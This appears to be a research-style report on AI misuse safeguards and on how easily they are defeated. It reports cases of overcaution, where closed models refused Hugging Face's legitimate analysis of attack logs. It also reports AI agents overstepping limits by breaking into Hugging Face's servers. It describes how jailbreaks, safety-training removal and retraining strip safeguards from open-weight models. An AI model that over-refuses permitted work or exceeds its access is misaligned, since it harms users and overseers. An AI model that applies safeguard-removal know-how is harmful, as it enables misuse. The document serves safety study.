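CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded the model would, and tested the American models with the classifiers used in their public versions. The gap therefore reflects all the safeguards together, not just refusal training. Z.ai's hosted service might refuse more requests than the downloaded model.

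CAISI calls GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security "mixed", partly because none of 31 public attacks hijacked the model in a different kind of test. Hijacking means getting a model to carry out a stranger's instructions hidden in an email or document. Resistance to hijacking protects the person using the model but does not stop that person from misusing it.

### An answer is not always help

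A jailbreak can make a model more likely to answer but make its answers less useful. CAISI measured how detailed answers were by listing keywords that a relevant answer to each request should contain, then counting how many appeared. In both cyber and biology, jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which a test of compliance alone would not have shown.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 10 out of 100 dangerous requests, and each answer contains 60% of the relevant detail. Together, those answers contain as much detail as six complete ones. If a jailbreak gets the model to answer 20 more requests, each with only 15% of the detail, that adds the equivalent of three complete answers. The jailbreak triples the number of answers but increases the total detail by only half. Even that increase may overstate the extra help, because 15% of a procedure is often useless.

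Keywords are a rough measure of help. CAISI notes that its biology test doesn't check accuracy, and a wrong instruction can contain all the right terms. This matters because novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues often couldn't tell when a model had given them a wrong DNA sequence. An expert would be more likely to notice the error, and might also get more from an incomplete answer.

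Skilled attackers may not face the same loss of detail. UK AISI found that its experts' jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with nearly the accuracy of a similarly capable model without safeguards. CAISI used public jailbreaks, while AISI's experts tailored their attacks to each system. The models also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a novice who copies a public jailbreak may get poor answers from the same model that gives an expert good ones.

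CAISI also left GLM-5.2's safety training in place. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only what people can do by changing their prompts.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The effort testers need to jailbreak a system is the closest evidence for E(r), the delay that safeguards add in Clymer and colleagues' formula. UK AISI timed its experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The experts needed ten minutes for the earlier system, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

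This is good evidence that companies can make safeguards much harder to defeat, but it doesn't show how fast safeguards are improving in general, because the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI also found large differences between developers' systems of about the same age, so if different companies made the two systems, part of the 40-fold difference could reflect the developer rather than progress over time.

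Several other results from AISI point to the same unevenness:

- It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.
- Jailbreaks for requests outside biology were often much easier to find, even on the same model.
- Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, although they refused others on the same subject.
- More capable models weren't noticeably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

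AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. A developer can therefore improve them deliberately, but they won't necessarily improve on their own as models get better.

Its figures cover models released up to October 2025, and companies have since added further protection. Some more recent evidence suggests the gap between developers remains wide. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple attacks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this test itself.

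Seven hours is probably a short delay for a skilled person planning a mass-casualty attack, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak. The delay may also grow if the host notices the jailbreak and fixes the weakness, because the attacker then has to find another.

An earlier example involved a person who needs answers to 40 dangerous requests and can use two answers a day, which takes 20 days with an unprotected model. Suppose an expert needs one day to find a jailbreak, a novice needs 30, and the host fixes each jailbreak after five days of use. The person then needs four jailbreaks to finish.

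| Person (invented figures) | No safeguards | One jailbreak that keeps working | Host repairs each jailbreak after five days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, one day per jailbreak | 20 days | 21 days | 24 days |
| Novice, 30 days per jailbreak | 20 days | 50 days | 140 days |

The safeguards add four days for the expert, even with quick repairs, and four months for the novice, though many novices would give up before then. Quick repairs make a much bigger difference when strong safeguards make each jailbreak hard to find.

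The example assumes that every jailbreak is as hard to find as the last, and that the host never bans the person. Bans would lengthen the delay for both. AISI partners with the companies whose systems it tests, so its experts presumably don't face the same risk of losing their accounts or being reported to the police. But a public jailbreak that worked well would remove most of the novice's delay until the host blocked it.

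### Misuse that hosts found

One advantage of records of real misuse over tests is that the attackers were really trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they aren't typical of misuse.

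The 154-page document describes five biology case studies in which researchers used Claude for advanced work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The researchers had evaded Claude's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, and Anthropic banned their accounts.

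In one case from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains that this was gain-of-function research, which can lead to vaccines but can also produce more dangerous viruses. Anthropic didn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it wasn't sure what they intended.

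The headlines about blocked efforts to build weapons therefore overstate the evidence. The cases show that trained people hid their work from a host that eventually noticed, but not that anyone was building a weapon. They also don't show that Claude made a difference to what these people could do, since a scientist who can run such experiments can presumably write a grant application without a model.

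The cases are still relevant because the laboratory trials have tested only novices. They suggest that some of the users who should worry a host most will look like ordinary professionals, and that their requests may give no reason to refuse. The regional controls had already failed to keep these users out. Later investigation caught them because it could connect an account's activity with other signs of who was using it.

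Anthropic's cyber cases involve much clearer harm. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude at every stage from researching targets to sorting stolen data. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also stole login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

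Anthropic disrupted these operations only after the attackers had stolen the data. The safeguards on the models they used clearly left a good deal of help available. One attacker also spent about three weeks using a stolen AI service key to attack other organisations. Stolen keys weaken identity checks and bans, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic judges how much AI helped each attacker from the speed, scale and depth of the operation. This is reasonable because investigators can't rerun a crime without the model, but it doesn't measure uplift. Some of these groups were capable before they used Claude, and several also used other automated tools.

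The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone used a model from that class to copy its abilities. The company attributes much of this to the models' stronger safeguards. That could be correct, but there are other possible explanations. Mythos 5 is open only to a small number of trusted partners, so most criminals never had a chance to use it. Attackers may also have avoided Fable because a model that was easier to misuse was good enough, in which case Fable's safeguards moved the misuse to other models without preventing it. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detects.

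Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that figure covers breaches of all its rules, including those on where people may use Claude, and one person can open several accounts. A rise in bans could mean better detection, more misuse or more people trying to use Claude from blocked countries.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

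Refusing more requests to reduce misuse can also block legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. According to TechNode's *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it had more than 17,000 attack logs to analyse, but a leading American commercial model refused to process them because they contained real exploit code and attack commands.

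CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the closed models whose safeguards blocked the work because they misclassified the investigation as an attempt to exploit a system. Hugging Face instead completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the logs inside the company.

Investigators have to examine the attackers' code, and a request to explain that code is as dual-use as a request to write it, so the refusals weren't simply a malfunction. GLM-5.2 will do technical cyber work regardless of who requests it, which made it useful to Hugging Face and is also why it worries SaferAI.

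Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. The incident supports a narrower claim than Delangue's, that a defender can urgently need a model that doesn't refuse. One investigation can't show how often this happens or whether defenders gain more from such models than attackers do.

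Vetted access could reduce the problem without publishing any weights. If a host has already approved a company's security team, the team can use a less restricted version of the model as soon as something goes wrong. This only helps organisations that applied before they needed it. A host could also set up a fast approval process for emergencies, though attackers would try to use it.

### Why a better filter still blocks harmless work

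Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose that a company has a million conversations about cybersecurity and that 100 of them are malicious. With invented accuracy figures, the company could choose between two settings:

| Setting | Malicious conversations caught | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmless share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
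| Strict: catches 95% of malicious and blocks 1% of harmless ones | 95 | about 10,000 | 99% |
| Lenient: catches 80% of malicious and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones | 80 | about 1,000 | 93% |

The strict setting catches 15 more malicious conversations but also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each malicious conversation could cause. A company might reasonably accept that many wrongly blocked conversations when the danger is a pandemic virus. It probably wouldn't for routine security work, because legitimate users would move to another model, perhaps one with no safeguards.

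UK AISI points out that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend without making the model less useful. This may be part of the reason biology is better protected than cybersecurity, since many more people need to examine exploit code for their jobs than need detailed instructions for working with a dangerous virus.

The example also shows why the share of conversations a filter blocks is a poor measure of its success. Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5, whose classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, combines malicious and harmless use. Judging the filter would require knowing how much of the malicious use it caught and how much of the harmless use it interrupted.

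Classifiers take computing power as well, which is why OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. Suppose that checking everything with a large classifier would add 20% to the cost of running a model. If a small classifier adds 1% and passes only 5% of conversations to the large one, the total is

1% + (5% × 20%) = 2%

The saving comes with a risk of missing more malicious conversations, because the large classifier checks only what the small one flags. If each catches 95% of the malicious conversations that reach it, together they catch about 90%.

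AISI says that the progress it saw in biology followed several simultaneous changes, including better safety training, quicker repairs and real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. AISI timed attacks on complete systems, so its results can't show how much each layer contributed. A company deciding which layer to fund would need to repeat the test with each layer switched off in turn.

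### What a direct trial would involve

OpenAI has come closest to comparing protected and unprotected versions of one model. On its exploit-writing test, the restrictions on ordinary accounts removed about 97% of what GPT-6 Astra could do for approved users. But the model worked alone, so the result doesn't show how much of that ability a determined person could recover by rewording requests, splitting up the work or using a jailbreak.

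CAISI also ran the closed models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their classifiers off to measure what the models could do, and with them on to test their safeguards. The difference between the two sets of results doesn't show how much help the safeguards remove, because the tests used different measures. On ExploitBench, for example, CAISI scored how powerful an exploit the model built in the capability test, but counted how many messages the model completed before a refusal or block in the safeguard test. Scoring the exploits in both configurations would give a direct comparison for a model working by itself.

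A trial with people would need three groups, one with only the internet, one with the protected model and one with the unprotected version. The result would be

share of uplift removed = (unprotected − protected) ÷ (unprotected − internet only)

where each term is a group's success rate. With the success rates from the earlier invented example (10%, 14% and 30%), the share is 80%.

Such a trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 30% at the usual level of statistical significance. That is somewhat more than Hong and colleagues had in their laboratory trial. Detecting the residual uplift, the difference between 10% and 14%, would take about 1,000 people in each group. A trial of realistic size could therefore show that safeguards remove much of the help without showing whether the remainder is small or zero.

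Choosing the task is harder. On harmless laboratory tasks like those in Hong's trial, the protected and unprotected versions would give much the same answers, so a test of the safeguards would need participants to ask for help that the model is supposed to withhold. Researchers could limit the danger by having participants only plan an attack, as Amazon did, but they would then learn how far safeguards reduce help with planning, not with practical work.

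Participants would also need enough time and motivation to try to get past the safeguards. Testing with students who stop at the first refusal would overstate how well the safeguards hold up against real attackers. Professional testers would get past them more easily than most novices could. Researchers could pay people for each success and record how long they kept trying, which would give a success rate for each level of effort. Clymer and colleagues' formula requires those rates, and they can't be calculated from testers' times alone.

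## What happens to protection once the weights are public

UK AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to get past the safeguards of a well-defended closed model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can instead change its weights to remove the safety training. The protection left after release depends on how hard that change is and on what knowledge remains in the model afterwards.

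### Refusal training comes off cheaply

Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. In her interview with RAND, she called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and said many capable actors could do it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, also concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a later user could make. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tested altered models and found almost no guardrails left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users won't have the skill or incentive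 to remove them, so its main concern is highly motivated attackers.

Skill is becoming less of an obstacle to removing a model's guardrails. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the process can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz runs Alice, a company that tests models' safety for developers. He said the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it.

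A laptop at that price can run only small models, which generally contain less knowledge. The strongest open-weight models need far more powerful machines, though people can rent these by the hour. The unprotected models that are cheapest to run are therefore among the less dangerous ones.

### The safety gap

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, measures how much a model's dangerous ability increases when its refusals are removed. It compares models before and after removal on three things: how many questions about hazardous biology they answer correctly, how often they comply with dangerous requests, and how well they write. The last check matters because removing refusals clumsily could leave a model that agrees to everything but produces nonsense.

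They multiply the first two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is how much a model's dangerous capability increases when its safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models tended to refuse dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards answered most of them. Larger models also got more biology questions right, and the gap widened with size.

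An example with invented figures shows why:

| Model | Accuracy | Requests answered, before and after | Effective capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10%, 90% | 4%, 36% | 32 points |
| Large | 80% | 10%, 90% | 8%, 72% | 64 points |

Refusal training and its removal each work equally well on both models here. The gap between how much a model helps before and after removal is twice as large for the large model only because it contains twice as much knowledge. A developer who builds a more knowledgeable model and protects it in the same way is therefore relying on the same weak protection to withhold more knowledge.

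The gap is most useful for deciding how far to trust a model's refusals. It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero, however dangerous it was, because there would be no refusals to remove.

The accuracy scores also need some caution. They come from WMDP-Bio, a public test with four answers per question, so a model that knows nothing would still score about 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Larger models may be better at spotting such clues, so some of the growth in the gap may reflect test-taking skill. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only two ways of removing safeguards and used small sets of questions. Their models are also old now. The direction of the result is still believable, because larger models in the same family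 usually know more.

### Thousands of altered copies

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Models altered this way outnumber those altered by other methods. The counts of 8,000 and 15,000 mentioned earlier came from different searches, so the three numbers don't form a trend. The tenfold rise in this one kind of listing is still good evidence of rapid growth, but it is weak evidence of danger, because many of the listed models may be small or nearly identical. People have since altered GLM-5.3, which is much more capable than the Llama models in FAR.AI's study.

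Nobody knows how much people use these altered copies or what for, and the evidence is anecdotal. Several people on X said they had used them to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI for research on bombing a building. Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries that altered models may encourage attackers as well as inform them. He has watched such models respond with cheerful enthusiasm to the idea of building a bomb, and fears the effect on someone who has no other social connections. Uplift trials can't detect this effect, because they recruit participants and assign them the task. Encouragement would raise *a*, the number of attempts in Clymer and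 colleagues' formula, even if nobody's chance of success changed. No one has yet measured how large the effect is, or whether it exists outside demonstrations.

Hosting sites could take down altered models, which would probably stop some casual users but would do less to stop determined ones. The developer of a popular tool for altering models told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if sites start removing models altered with it.

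The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their use is monitored. How well this works presumably depends on how similar the two models are.

### Training a model to resist change

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the model's knowledge largely intact. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that retraining usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. A little more retraining can remove the wrapper and restore the old ability.

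Tamper-resistance training tries to disrupt the ability itself. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on one collection of harmless text and one of harmful text. The training preserves the model's internal activity on the harmless text but pushes it in an unrelated direction on the harmful text, so that the model can no longer process the harmful subject properly. Some developers combine this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

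Researchers test a protected model by retraining it on harmful material and counting the steps it takes for the dangerous ability to return. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes this count as the usual measure. The earlier methods did badly on it. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps or fewer.

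Training steps are a poor unit for comparing safeguards because their size varies. If one safeguard withstands 1,000 steps of 8 examples each and another withstands 250 steps of 64, the first has the better score, even though it withstood 8,000 examples and the second withstood 16,000. A step also takes more compute on a larger model. And the count applies only to the attack the researchers tried, so a safeguard that lasts thousands of steps against one kind of retraining could fail quickly against another.

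No method is likely to make a model permanently safe. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that retraining sufficiently difficult.

How hard it must be to remove a model's safeguards depends on whether attackers share their results. Suppose that altering a model costs $50,000 and that 1,000 people want the altered version. Most wouldn't pay that much, but if one person does and publishes the result, the other 999 get it for free. The cost therefore has to deter whoever is most willing and able to pay, unless that person keeps the copy private. A criminal group might well keep its copy private to preserve an advantage over its rivals, while someone who objects to safeguards on principle has a strong reason to publish.

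Better AI agents will also make safeguards easier to remove. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker with a capable agent no longer needs much engineering skill, which leaves cost as the main barrier. The essay says that safeguards for open-weight models are improving but that the barriers are "still frighteningly low".

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

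A more promising approach is to stop the model learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology removed, and then tried to add the missing knowledge.

Their filter has two stages:

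1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 91% of all documents pass at this point, at very little cost.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. It keeps those below a set threshold and discards the rest. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, including biology texts labelled by experts, so that it could tell dangerous biology from the ordinary kind.

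The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The main phase of training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the final phase used 50 billion tokens that included more scientific and instructional material. For the strong filter, the researchers removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase the researchers also used the classifier, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

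Both versions therefore relied on the crude word list for most of their training, which removed a lot of harmless text along with the dangerous text. The researchers chose this because they would rather discard a useful document than miss a harmful one. This choice also means the experiment provides less evidence about the more precise two-stage filter than the filter's prominence in the paper might suggest.

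### How the filtered models did

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. They didn't test whether the models could help someone make a weapon. To stop models guessing their way to a good score on WMDP-Bio, they made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the other, the options are never shown together, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

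On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking reduced scores further. Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores on questions in 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

The researchers tested school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of both measures of ordinary ability because those subjects overlap with the material they had removed. That was sensible for the experiment, but the reassuring result on ordinary ability doesn't cover the people most likely to notice the loss, such as a virologist who wants to use the model for legitimate work.

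The filter's main advantage was that it made the models harder to tamper with. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance when the researchers retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Models protected by other methods withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

When the researchers retrained the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Businesses often retrain open-weight models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

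| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on text about biological threats | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Resists about as well as filtering, perhaps slightly better |
| Retraining on harmless text | Resists | Fails quickly | – |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Some protection | More protection | Resists |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
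| Retraining, with the answer also in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, hoping this would make it harder to teach the model the truth later. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific texts in two ways, one with subtle errors and one with glaring ones, and added the results to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the model's test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the model more familiar with the subject, and so better at guessing the answers.

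### What 10,000 steps cost

The retraining that the filtered models withstood took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that would cost only about $100. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the same retraining on a model 100 times as large would cost about $10,000, which a small organisation could afford.

An attacker's total cost would be higher, because the researchers used a ready-made collection of relevant texts and already had the skill to run the experiment. They also stopped at 10,000 steps, so the filter might have withstood much more retraining. But the 305 million tokens they used were less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and a determined group could try far more.

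*Deep Ignorance* is therefore strong evidence that filtering lasts much longer than earlier safeguards, but weak evidence that it would stop a well-funded attacker. Filtering may help largely by requiring more expertise from attackers. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to make it available. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find the right material and train the model on it, which takes some understanding of the subject. The novices who worry biosecurity experts lack that understanding, though they could still download a copy that someone else had retrained.

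### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination worked once the researchers also retrained the model.

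This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web, since they can look up what they never learned. The researchers reply that such a model would probably add little, because a person who can use the search tool could find the same information directly. Zhang and colleagues' trial offers some support for this, as models gave novices no advantage on the one task for which everybody received the key research paper.

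A novice who finds a paper may still need a model to explain what it means or to work out why an attempt failed. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them, so they don't show how well a filtered model would do these harder tasks. A model that lacks the background knowledge might explain a specialist paper badly. Testing that would require longer tasks and probably a model more capable than one with 6.9 billion parameters.

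A model trained without dual-use knowledge can still use that knowledge when it is supplied from outside, and in a closed model this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could filter dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users could consult. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while other users would get answers without that knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such a rule, although it could keep the database private.

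### Evo 2 and other biological models

Results from biological sequence models are less encouraging. These models learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict what a sequence does or to design new sequences. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Later retraining partly restored the ability they had tried to withhold.

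This doesn't directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on factual questions in English, not on predictions about genetic material. Partly regaining the ability to make those predictions is also a long way from designing a working virus. But the result suggests that resistance found in one kind of model can't be assumed in another. One possible explanation is that a sequence model learns general rules from the genomes in its training data, so it needs relatively little new data to extend them to the missing ones.

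The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may help users recreate what developers of biological tools have filtered out. Agents might also approximate some functions of restricted tools using published papers, public datasets and open-source software. The Forum calls its assessment preliminary and cites as evidence that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. Recreating a missing ability is harder than running a working tool, so the concern is about what agents may become able to do.

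### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole subject that most users don't need. Casper and colleagues find that removing data on entire fields of science or engineering seems to create durable safeguards, but removing narrower scientific topics doesn't, perhaps because a model can work out the missing part from what remains. Filtering also gives little lasting protection against general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests.

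Developers can leave specialised virology out of a model's training data with fairly little loss, because the model can write software, summarise contracts and teach history without it. Hacking is harder to leave out because it shares most of its skills with ordinary programming. A page that explains how a common mistake lets an intruder into a system also teaches programmers to avoid it. If a developer removed only the openly malicious material, the model could probably still piece together much of the ability from what it knew about software. Removing everything useful to an attacker would make the model bad at programming, and few people would want it.

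A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and this weakness would probably matter more in cybersecurity. A model that looks for flaws in a program usually has the program in front of it, and its tools show whether an attempt worked. It relies less on remembered facts about particular dangers and more on general reasoning about code, which no filter can remove without damaging the model.

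Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question how far filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. If it can't limit them much, filtering is better suited to biological threats, where models have helped novices least in practice. Participants in Hong's study gained little from models in the laboratory, while models can already carry out much of a cyber attack themselves. Filtering could still be well worth doing, because a pandemic would do far more damage than almost any cyber attack.

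### Problems nobody has solved

Even in biology, filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one implementation was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think the outcome may depend on the details of the filter. Which details matter is hard to determine because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues found the same problem in frontier developers' public statements about their filters.

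It is also unclear whether data filtering will keep working as models grow. A larger model that learns more from each example might pick up a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. If a filter catches 99% of 100,000 relevant documents, the remaining 1,000 may be too few to teach a small model much but enough for a larger one. A filter designed for English could also miss the same facts in other languages.

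No one can reliably predict which abilities a model will develop from a given set of data. Models sometimes infer general facts from scattered hints, so a dangerous ability could conceivably develop from documents that are each harmless. Filtering out one subject might also unintentionally weaken the model's abilities in another. A developer may discover either problem only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again, which makes experiments on the largest models very expensive.

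*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends combining filtering, later safety training and evaluation, but warns that some models might still enable acute misuse if developers released them openly. To find out whether a model poses this risk, a developer has to test what it can do after someone has tried hard to make it dangerous, as OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* did for gpt-oss. A model could fail that test even if it refused every dangerous request at release.

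## How far open models trail, and what independent training costs

An attacker who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model gets only what that model can do, so the added danger depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually express this lag in months. For cyber attacks, most recent estimates fall between four and seven months, but no comparable figure seems to exist for biology.

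### Turning test scores into months

Researchers calculate the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses this method to measure how long open-weight models took to reach each of a series of accuracy thresholds after a closed model had.

A small difference in an open-weight model's score can greatly change its measured lag, because the best closed-model score rises in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 100 in January and a new one scored 110 in May. An open-weight model released in July is six months behind if it scores 100 but only two months behind if it scores 101, because no closed model reached 101 before May. Drawing a line through the closed models' scores avoids this problem. A straight line between the January and May scores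 passes 101 within about two weeks, so an open-weight model scoring 101 in July would be roughly five and a half months behind.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. If an open-weight model is four months behind on the day of its release and the next good one appears three months later, the lag grows to seven months before the new release and averages five and a half. An estimate made on release day gives the smallest figure.

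Most estimates combine several tests. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It plots abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. For general ability, CAISI fitted the formula to results from 15 sets of tests and 35 models.

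The method works even when models haven't all taken the same tests. But it describes each model with a single number, so it can misjudge one that is unusually good at some tasks and poor at others.

### What the cyber tests found

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had earlier estimated a lag of six to ten months, based on internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

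The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so the comparison is least certain for the hardest tasks.

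The second kind of test used longer exercises such as "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI ran it ten times for most models, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber work, so DeepSeek's lag on this exercise was at least seven months. The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better.

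AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has few of them. They also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| Cost at the developers' advertised prices | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
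| One run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Average task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Average task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised prices. At those prices, 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus. Cheap retries help when a model sometimes succeeds, but not when it can never complete a step.

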